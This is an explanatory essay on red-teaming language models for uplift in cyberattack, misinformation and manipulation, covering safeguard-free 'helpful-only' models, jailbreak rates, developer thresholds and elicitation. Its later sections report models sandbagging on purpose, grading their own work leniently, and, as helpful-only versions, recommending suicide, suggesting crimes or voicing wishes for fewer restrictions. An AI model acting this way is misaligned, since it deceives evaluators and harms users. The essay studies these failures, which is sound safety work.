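# Testing language models for the help they give to misinformation, manipulation and cyberattacks

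## What is uplift, and why test a model with its safeguards off?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own, including answers, essays and computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model that helps an engineer find a flaw in a program can also help an intruder find it, and a model that writes fluent advertising copy can also write fluent propaganda. The companies that build the most capable models, and a few government institutes, therefore test them before release for misuse, including cyberattacks, misinformation and the manipulation of individual people. Many of these tests use a special version of the model without the safeguards in the public version.

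*Red-teaming* means testing a system as an adversary would, to find the harm it could do or permit. *Safeguards* are everything that stops a model from helping with harm. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Outside the model, they add filters that check requests and answers, and they limit who gets access.

Testers most want to know a model's *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than the same person could do with other available tools. For example, someone who knows nothing about plumbing might take four hours to fix a dripping tap using a search engine and a few videos, but only one hour using a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is the three hours saved, not the repair itself, because the person would have fixed the tap anyway. A plumber who asked the chatbot the same questions would gain almost nothing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro,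 Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to misuse, where the relevant measure is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with conventional tools such as web search.

The tap example also separates three things that people often confuse: capability, refusal and uplift. Capability is whether the chatbot can explain how to mend a tap, and refusal is whether it declines to. If its maker had trained it never to discuss plumbing, it would still have the capability, and anyone who found a way round the training could use it. Uplift is how much the chatbot helps a particular person, so it depends on the person as well as the model. A very capable model gives no uplift to someone who already knows the subject or could have found the same information with a search engine, and a model that refuses nothing gives none if its answers are wrong.

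Commercial releases show that a developer can change what a model refuses without changing what it is able to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the developer's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two products with the same underlying ability because their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are identical. Fable, for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, for vetted users, has looser safeguards in those fields.

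Uplift is the hardest of the three to establish, and testers have often left it out. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming exercises tend to end as soon as a model produces harmful content, so testers don't learn whether a user could have done anything with it. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline measure of what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. An alarming answer from a model may only paraphrase a page that anyone can find.

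### Why the safeguards come off

One reason to test a model with its safeguards off, even if the public only uses it with them on, is that safeguards fail. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways an adversary can get at the underlying ability. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding inputs that make it comply despite its training. Customers who adapt a model to their own data can erode its refusals in the process. Thieves or insiders can take the weights. Some developers publish the weights themselves, and anyone can then run the resulting *open-weight model* on their own machines, where the developer can no longer filter requests or close an account.

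The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AISI had found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards, for every system it had examined. Some safeguards had become much harder to beat, and the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor. The new model's own refusals still failed to stop about one attempt in twelve. Further filters stand behind those refusals, but testers have to examine the model without any of these safeguards to learn what happens when every layer fails.

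Testing a closed model with its safeguards off gives early notice of what open-weight models may soon be able to do, which testing it with safeguards on does not. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays about this size, an ability that a company keeps behind safeguards today will be available without them in another developer's model within a year.

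Another reason to test a model with its safeguards off is that a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology. OpenAI asked the model sixty multiple-choice questions on the unwritten laboratory know-how that someone making a biological weapon would need. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That figure is an upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. Whether Astra scored above or below the expert baseline therefore depends on how refusals are counted.

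Developers deal with this by making a *helpful-only model*, a test version trained to help with any request. They use it to measure ability, and ordinary customers never use it. Sometimes it is an earlier draft of the model, saved before safety training began. But Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests in one process, so that no draft without refusals exists and they have to make the helpful-only version on purpose. Testers who use a helpful-only model usually switch off the surrounding filters as well.

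A result from a helpful-only model does not show how dangerous the released product is, so Bowen and colleagues argue for testing both versions. Testing only the safeguarded version isn't enough either, because a model that refuses may or may not have dangerous abilities. They reason that if the helpful-only version has no dangerous abilities, a developer can probably release the model even when its refusals are weak, though weak refusals are a bad sign for the next, more capable model. If the helpful-only version is dangerous but the safeguarded one refuses reliably, a hosted service with restrictions may be safe, but publishing the weights is not. If the helpful-only version is dangerous and the safeguarded one complies with harmful requests, the developer should not release the model in any form until its safeguards improve.

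In early 2025, few companies met this standard. Bowen and colleagues found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and that they used imprecise labels for the version without them. Meta, for example, described some cyber tests as run "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests. Outside testers mostly had access only to the version with safeguards. Practice has since changed in at least some places. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic engaged outside evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

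### What the unskilled user lacks

Uplift depends on who is using the model. Testers worry most about the *novice*, a test participant or imagined attacker without training in the relevant skill, because experts are fewer and many of them could already do the harm. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. Every would-be attacker starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise, staff or an audience, and a model adds some of the missing ones. Whether the harm becomes possible depends on the gap that remains, and the missing rungs differ considerably between cyberattack, misinformation and manipulation.

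A novice who wants to carry out a cyberattack mainly lacks skill. Breaking into a company's network requires finding a weakness, turning it into a working means of entry, and then moving around inside without getting caught. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need for them, from under a year to more than ten years, which gives some idea of how much a novice would have to learn. The whole operation takes place on computers, so a model that supplies the skill supplies most of what the novice lacks.

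Misinformation is different, because writing a false story takes no special training. Someone who wants to spread one lacks the time to write it in hundreds of versions, perhaps in several languages, and an audience that will see it and believe it. A model can do the writing almost for free, but it does not provide the audience. Musheno points out, in discussing propaganda, that political influence still requires listeners and a platform to reach them on. Testing only whether a model can write convincing falsehoods therefore measures the part of the job that was already easiest.

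Manipulation targets particular people, for example to get a pensioner to transfer her savings or an employee to hand over a password. An unskilled manipulator lacks access to the target and influence over them. Influence may come from patience, knowing what the target fears, or convincing them that he is somebody else. A model can plausibly help with much of this, since it can keep up a conversation for weeks and adjust its tone to the replies. It may be less useful for getting the target to answer the first message. This harm is also awkward to study, because a realistic trial means manipulating someone.

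All three cases change when the model is an *agent*, a model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A novice using a chatbot has to understand the advice and carry it out, and may fail at either, but a novice using an agent may only have to state the goal. The novice can then do about as much with the model as the model can do alone, which is why testers run many cyber tests without a human participant.

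### Who runs the tests, and when

Developers run most of the tests, since they have the model first and know it best. They also have an interest in the result, which is one reason to bring in outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, mentions outside groups, including government organisations, that examined cyber risk, harmful manipulation and other dangers. OpenAI had Irregular, a security firm, test Astra's cyber abilities, and gave a helpful-only version to SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. RAND, an American research institute with long experience of defence questions, published two related studies in 2024. One was a controlled comparison of teams planning a biological attack with and without a language model, which found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. The other examined how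 thieves might steal a model's weights.

AISI is the most established of the public bodies. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than thirty systems, using methods that ranged from automatically marked question sets to studies of human uplift. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on goodwill. Companies could also stop cooperating because of outside pressure. In October 2026 The Straits Times carried a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, and had then dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

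The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. An Associated Press story of November 2026, which PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and reports that its staff now answer informally to a White House office. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not make it public. As a result, outsiders can say much less about the American government's testing than about the British government's.

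Developers start testing a model well before release. They save snapshots during training and examine them for early signs of unusual ability. They then decide whether their own staff may use the model. Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review, its first such review, before opening the model to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. Developers and outside testers then run fuller tests, which help developers choose safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Developers usually compare the results with ability levels, set in advance, that call for stronger protection. A bad result can cause delays. OpenAI put off parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its defences.

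Outside testers generally start late and have to work quickly. When AISI examined how easily overseers could monitor Astra's reasoning, it could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. It also warned that the short testing time had limited the depth of its analysis.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

Developers worried about misuse of language models before they began testing for it in this way. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and impersonate others online. It released progressively larger versions and then, in November, the complete model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought OpenAI had been too cautious. GPT-2 was weak by current standards, and the company had acted mostly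 on a guess about what people would do with it. It had more evidence for GPT-4, released in March 2023. It spent about six months on safety work and engaged more than fifty outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity and misinformation, to red-team the model, including early versions with few safeguards. The experts reported what they could get the model to do. This revealed a good deal about its capabilities and refusals but rather little about uplift, because they did not run a control group.

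By 2026 the worry had shifted from fake text to working cyberattacks. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, all without human guidance. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require it to restrict the model, but on 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave access to a limited group of partners for defensive security work.

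## What result would count as dangerous?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that left it free to release Mythos Preview, sets limits for dangers from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company assesses cyberattacks and manipulation under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with a new California law on AI transparency.

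A *capability threshold* is a preset level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Setting it before testing matters because a company that has already spent heavily on a model would struggle to judge impartially which score was too high. To set thresholds, developers usually begin with threat modelling, which means systematically working out how different attackers could use a model to do harm. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, many developers' frameworks cover abilities that could help attackers more than defenders.

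These thresholds concern very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ransomware that closed one hospital for a week would fall far short of that. A model can therefore stay below a company's thresholds and still be useful to ordinary criminals.

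### Thresholds for cyberattack

Anthropic has two tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with live operations that use known techniques. It may automate some of the work, but a large operation still needs people to steer it. A Tier 2 model carries out complete operations by itself, develops new offensive methods, and adapts to keep its foothold in the target's systems. A model that could run a whole attack unaided, but only with textbook techniques, would fall between the two, meeting one part of the Tier 2 definition but not another. In September 2026, Anthropic left Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, reasoning that the model was completing more tasks alone but had not yet shown any novel offensive ability.

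OpenAI set its current cyber risk levels in the 15 April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the *High* level if it removes the bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

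A model reaches the *Critical* level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and writes working exploits for them (programs that use a flaw to gain entry or control) without human help. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it devises a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carries it out from start to finish. According to OpenAI, a High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model creates one with no ready precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

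OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The upper two of its three cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. But this framework is concerned with a far smaller harm, a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI uses nearly the same description of a dangerous model for two sizes of disaster whose financial damage differs by a factor of a hundred or more. This suggests that it did not derive the description from either figure.

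Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has the shortest definition. Under it, a model reaches the critical level for cyber if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

Google also sets an *alert threshold* below the critical level, to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. For example, if Google tests a model in January and does not test its successors as thoroughly until July, a model just under the critical level in January could have a successor that crosses it in April. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, consulting outside experts if they think it necessary. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing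 the alert threshold. That is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also means that an alert does not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

The April 2026 version also introduced "tracked" levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, warns against confusing these with alert thresholds. A tracked level describes a danger in itself, whereas an alert threshold only indicates that a model may be getting close to one. Google has set tracked levels for biological and similar weapons and for a model's ability to evade oversight, but not for cyberattack or manipulation. In those two areas, the alert threshold is the only threshold below the critical level.

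### Thresholds for manipulation

Anthropic's tiers for manipulation depend mostly on how much of an influence campaign a model can run. A model is in Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. Infrastructure here refers more to what the campaign runs on, such as its accounts, than to the quality of its arguments. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run deceptive operations end to end, choosing targets systematically, with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and to change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

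A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it, so that additional severe harm could reasonably be expected. Google labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change a good deal.

Neither company has a threshold for writing a convincing false story. Models have been able to do that for years, so testing for it would no longer show which models are more dangerous.

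### How the thresholds compare

| Threshold | Help to a person, or autonomous action? | Baseline | Could a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber Tier 1 | Help, with some automation | None stated | Mostly |
| Anthropic, cyber Tier 2 | Autonomous action | None stated | Partly: experts must judge what is novel |
| OpenAI, cyber High | Mainly automation | None in the level itself | Partly: a tester must decide which bottlenecks matter |
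| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Autonomous action | None in the level itself | More easily met than ruled out |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help | A world without generative AI | No: it depends on a forecast of harm |
| Anthropic, manipulation Tier 1 | Share of the work automated | Loosely, a campaign by several skilled people | Partly: someone must first list the steps |
| Anthropic, manipulation Tier 2 | Autonomous action | None stated | Only with human participants |
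| Google DeepMind, manipulation | The model's effect on the people it talks to | A world without generative AI | The change in beliefs, yes; the severe harm, no |

These definitions almost never mention novices, which is surprising given how much of the public worry is about unskilled people. Developers treat biology differently. OpenAI defines its High level for biological and chemical weapons as meaningful help to novices, meaning people with only a basic technical background, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Its High level for cyber mentions neither novices nor 2021. OpenAI comes closest in the governance framework, where it describes the middle cyber tier as substantial uplift to "small organizations". An experiment showing that beginners broke into twice as many systems with a model's help would be direct evidence about Google's cyber level and Anthropic's Tier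 1. It would provide little evidence about whether a model had reached OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's Tier 2, since both describe what the model does alone.

The difference is reasonable because a person has to culture a pathogen by hand, whereas a novice with a capable agent can attack a computer system about as well as the agent can alone. Thresholds for autonomous action therefore cover the novice indirectly. But they may be too high to catch a model that isn't fully autonomous but still turns many beginners into competent intruders.

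The choice of baseline affects what counts as uplift. Google DeepMind compares each model with a world that has no generative AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline when it decides which dangers to track, although it does not repeat that baseline in its cyber levels. Both baselines stay fixed as technology improves, so a new model counts as adding all the help it gives, even if a free model already offers the same help. This prevents a company from arguing that its model is harmless because last year's was nearly as bad. Google does consider rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

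Google's cyber level is the hardest to test because it rests on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 2%, it would add $1 billion a year of expected harm. Google's definition could be read as covering this case, because the attack itself would be severe, or as excluding it, because the added expected harm is modest. No laboratory exercise can measure either probability, because both depend on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. The GovAI review similarly criticizes Google's levels for biological and similar weapons, because the company does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

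Anthropic's percentages look more exact than they are. Whether a model automates more than half of the steps in a campaign depends on how the tester divides the work into steps. The same model may score 40% if "create the accounts" counts as one step and 60% if it counts as five. The 10% limit on human oversight is similarly unclear, since it could refer to hours worked or decisions made. The rest of Tier 2 has a different problem, which is that only a human can come to trust a model or keep a changed belief. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on simulated people and, partly for that reason, called the Tier 2 result inconclusive.

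OpenAI's definition of its Critical level depends on words such as "many" and "hardened". When OpenAI decided in September 2026 that Astra had reached this level, the evidence included working chains of exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These are serious feats, but whether they amount to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. Ruling the level out would be harder still, because a model that fails against ten systems might succeed against the eleventh. OpenAI allows for this by acting before it is sure. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced tighter controls because OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level.

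A danger threshold can be defined so that a test could settle whether a model has crossed it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which it wrote from the point of view of an imaginary developer. The threshold is meant to identify a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. A model crosses it if testers, having made a proper effort to get its best performance, find that it can solve with 50% reliability offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two laboratories could run that test and probably agree on the answer, but METR has to assume that a model with that score could also do great damage outside the test.

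In practice, developers combine the two approaches. They write a broad definition of the danger, choose test scores that would suggest a model is near it, and leave the final decision to people. OpenAI calls such scores "indicative thresholds", and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs them with other evidence before making a recommendation to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Some subjectivity is probably unavoidable for now, but it gives people inside the company a lot of power. The GovAI review criticizes Google for not disclosing who makes which decisions or who can block a release.

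### Is persuasion a severe risk?

The companies agree that cyberattack belongs on the list. They have disagreed about persuasion, which OpenAI included in its original framework and removed in April 2025. Under the revised version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the ability involved, and a threat that would be severe by OpenAI's definition. The harm must also be one that the tools of 2021 could not have caused in the same way, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit, citing its definition of severe harm but not going through each criterion. It also argued that many of the problems need remedies across society, such as technical standards and laws for showing where media came from. The company still forbids using its products for political manipulation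 and investigates influence operations that use them.

Google did the opposite five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced the new manipulation level on the grounds that someone could misuse a highly manipulative model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. They presented it as an application of Google's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people, so the company believed it had at least the start of a way to measure the danger. That July, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had already included persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas.

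Google DeepMind and OpenAI both seem to regard manipulation as a slow danger that people can resist, but they differ over whether such a danger belongs in a framework for severe risks. Google DeepMind recommends against very costly security for models at its manipulation level, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes harms of that kind.

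The disagreement also depends on what counts as harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers deaths, injuries and economic damage. An influence operation that swung a national election might kill nobody and cause no economic damage that anyone could calculate, so it would hardly count under that definition. The European Union's definition is wider. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. As METR restates the European approach, a systemic risk may threaten fundamental rights or society at large as well as health and safety. The effects of all four risks may cascade, be out of proportion to the effort behind them, or be hard to contain. Harmful manipulation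 here means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of decision-makers in important positions.

The wider definition has since appeared in the companies' own documents. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, with the Californian law in mind, it did not list manipulation among the risks, but its current summary does. OpenAI has not restored persuasion to its Preparedness Framework, but it lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in the governance framework it wrote partly for the European Code. The Code is very likely why OpenAI included manipulation, and it may well be why Anthropic did.

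OpenAI still sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing before release. The argument has some merit, because a campaign depends on real audiences and platforms that a laboratory can only imitate, as Anthropic's inconclusive result illustrates. But monitoring doesn't cover stolen or downloaded copies. OpenAI's approach also leaves it without a predefined test result for manipulation that would make a model too dangerous to release.

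### What the European Code requires of testers

The Code also affects when and how developers test. In METR's draft, which is based mainly on the Code, a developer starts assessing risk when it begins the first large stage of training, and always covers the four named risks. It then runs lighter, perhaps automated, tests at set points, such as each doubling of effective computing power or just before a new team gains access. It does a full assessment before the model goes on the European market, and again whenever the model's abilities or uses change materially.

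The developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. It may skip the repeat if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Independent evaluators receive the most capable versions, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. This makes testing with the safeguards off, which Bowen and colleagues found to be rare in early 2025, a routine practice for the developer.

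The developer defines tiers of ability for every risk it assesses, including at least one tier above anything its models can yet do. METR lets each company decide what the tiers contain and stresses that the Code does not prescribe the sample definitions. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for cyber offence but none for manipulation, so it does not fit this pattern.

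## Does a model with its safeguards off show all it can do?

A model that passes a test of a dangerous skill usually has that skill, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may have refused part of it, run out of time, lacked a tool that an attacker would have, or failed on purpose. In every case but the first, the model would look safer than it is, and developers rely on low scores when they decide that a release needs no further protection.

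### Which version did they test?

"Safeguards off" can describe either the helpful-only version of a model or the finished model, with its trained refusals but without its usual filters. Developers also test the product as sold, with its filters on. Anthropic has released its strongest models in Fable and Mythos pairs since June 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest pair in November. In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the version tested differs from one test to another.

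| Version | Where Anthropic used it | What a score can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Biological red-teaming and uplift trials; simulated influence campaigns | Roughly what a user could do if every refusal failed | Whether the released model would help |
| Finished model, filters off | Writing exploits for software flaws; malicious requests to a coding agent | Skill at the tasks it accepts, and how often it refuses | Skill at the tasks it refuses |
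| Finished model, filters on | An automated audit of its conduct; resistance to instructions hidden in emails and web pages | What ordinary users get | The ability behind the filters |

Test results can depend on which version of a model is tested. The finished Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 improper requests about elections and refused none of 300 legitimate ones. It also refused to run a simulated influence campaign, while the helpful-only version scored close to the maximum on that task. The finished version of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, refused too, but Anthropic found that the helpful-only version fell well short of running such an operation by itself. A tester with access only to the finished models would have seen both refuse and missed the difference in ability.

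A cyber test of Fable 5.1 with its filters on would mostly measure the older Claude Opus 4.8, because most of Anthropic's products pass flagged requests to that model. The filters fired throughout Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and the company published no separate results for it. Outside testers had the same problem with the earlier Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, that model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of computer work, and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch was visible in a separate log but not in the answers. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models twice, once on the tasks it had done alone and once on those that Opus had helped with.

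Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running cyber tests without the filters as standard practice. But the September card requires external evaluations to run with the blocking filters on, for security. Anthropic mentions this rule while describing an outside test of hidden instructions and does not explain how widely it applies. If it covered cyber tests, outsiders could no longer check Anthropic's own scores.

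Readers also have to check which version of the model each test used. The card's chapter on malicious use of agents opens with a statement that all its evaluations used the final model, but its influence-campaign test used the helpful-only version.

### Leftover refusals

Switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but without extra filters it still refused 90.3% of malicious requests when it worked as a coding agent. That test had 61 malicious prompts, including requests for malware, and Anthropic ran each one ten times. Refusals can't have mattered much in the tests of exploit writing, since the model succeeded in nearly every attempt at one of them. Those tasks resemble ordinary security research. On a task that looked more like a crime, the same model might score low because it refused, even if it was able to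 do the task.

In biology, refusals tended to lower the scores, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. That snapshot may lack some of the final model's skill, though this is a smaller problem than the refusals, and Anthropic calls the snapshot representative. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

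In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), Khursheed, Sosis and Roger examined five helpful-only models, partly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Few people had studied how such models behave. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were based on Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models: Jinx, built from Qwen3, and a version of Qwen3.5 altered to stop it refusing. Most complied with almost every harmful request, but the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did.

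Refusals are easy to notice because the model usually writes that it won't help. Testers can search the transcripts (the full records of each run) and count refusals separately from wrong answers. They can also report upper and lower bounds, as OpenAI did for Astra's biology questions. Trials with human participants also need to account for refusals, since participants in a RAND study of hacking met them too.

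### Did the testers get the model's best performance?

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, using prompts, tools, time and computing power. An attacker may spend months on one target and build tools for it. Testers usually have days or weeks to cover many tasks, so their scores are closer to a lower bound on what the model can do than an upper bound.

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a full attack. It uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides the work on each into 16 steps that a program can check. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 under two conditions, both with a limit of 300 turns. In one, the model worked until it stopped. In the other, the test software told it to keep trying whenever it gave up early without a full attack. The model completed 11.80 steps on average without these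 messages and 12.61 with them. The messages alone raised its score by about 7%, so the model had been stopping before it reached the limit of its ability.

Extra time and computing power are expensive, so testers have to limit how much they give a model. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 real flaws, Anthropic reported results at limits of two hours and six hours. Publishing both helps readers see whether a score is still rising at the longer limit, in which case it would probably rise further with more time. More computing power has also improved models' results on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

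A model's score can also depend on the software that connects it to the task. For ExploitBench, Anthropic used the standard software supplied with the benchmark rather than software designed for Claude. This makes different models' scores easier to compare, but it may understate what someone could do with a better setup.

Sometimes a model fails because the task is broken. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that it was impossible to solve, which meant that AISI could not judge a model's skill from its failure on the task. Reading transcripts can expose such faults, and it can also show when a model got too high a score by cheating. AISI built an automated monitor for cheating, revised it several times and checked it against examples that people had found by hand, but still treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum.

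Anthropic added a check on ExploitGym that the model had used the intended flaw and not some other route. It had the model under test do the checking, which is an odd choice because the model was judging its own work. In a separate experiment, Mythos 5.1 graded misbehaviour more leniently when the testers attributed it to Claude, though only by about 0.1 points out of ten.

### What else does helpful-only training change?

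The training that produces a helpful-only version of a model is meant to remove only its refusals, but it can change other behaviour too. OpenAI found that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which it used for internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users unprompted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper on how narrow training can cause broadly bad behaviour, names the helpful-only training as the likely cause.

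Khursheed and colleagues found similar problems in other models. Jinx suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist people better. Most of the models they tested also supported users who expressed delusions. To test whether training caused these problems, the researchers trained three models to comply with harmful requests, and many of the same problems appeared. Training on a similar amount of harmless material did not make the models egregiously misaligned.

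These side effects could distort a trial with people. Anthropic's biology testers, who generally used a helpful-only version, received overoptimistic plans and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model readily revised its plans when challenged, so people who knew the subject caught more of the errors. The final model had some of these faults too, but Anthropic thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, a trial that gave novices the helpful-only version would understate how much the final model could help them once someone had bypassed its refusals.

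Khursheed and colleagues reduced most of the faults by training models to have a consistent character as an assistant that helps with anything, instead of only training them to stop refusing. The models still often agreed with delusional users.

The most important result for tests of misinformation concerns Qwen, whose developers train it not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Khursheed and colleagues found that both helpful-only versions often gave strongly pro-party answers that played down human rights concerns, especially when the questions were in Chinese. According to figures that one of the researchers later posted in an online discussion of the study, the original Qwen3.5 took the party's line in 72.5% of cases, and either refused or took the party's line in 93.5%. The altered version never refused but took the party's line in 96.5%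 of cases, so slanted answers had apparently replaced the refusals. Jinx gave such answers half the time, and the helpful-only Claude models gave them rarely or never.

A model with this slant is a poor choice for measuring how well AI can write propaganda. Suppose a tester asks it for two misleading articles about human rights in China, one defending the government and one attacking it, and the first is fluent but the second is weak. An average score would not describe either article accurately. The tester might conclude from the second article that the model writes weak propaganda, although it could do much better on a subject where its training left no slant.

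A test that scores only the falsehoods a user requests would also miss slanted answers to honest questions, which can mislead people even when no user is malicious. Testers can reduce these errors by choosing subjects from several countries, asking for opposing positions on each, and repeating the questions in other languages. Checking only for refusals is not enough, because the altered Qwen3.5 would have passed that check.

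### Sandbagging

*Sandbagging* is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) says a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values.

Khursheed and colleagues used simple arithmetic to test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They gave each model a goal and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with it. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the normal version. The other helpful-only models did so about as often as their normal versions, or less often. Part of the gap for Opus 4.5 may come from test awareness, because the normal version often identified the situation as an evaluation and rejected the setup. The helpful-only version wrote in its reasoning that the goal took priority over accuracy.

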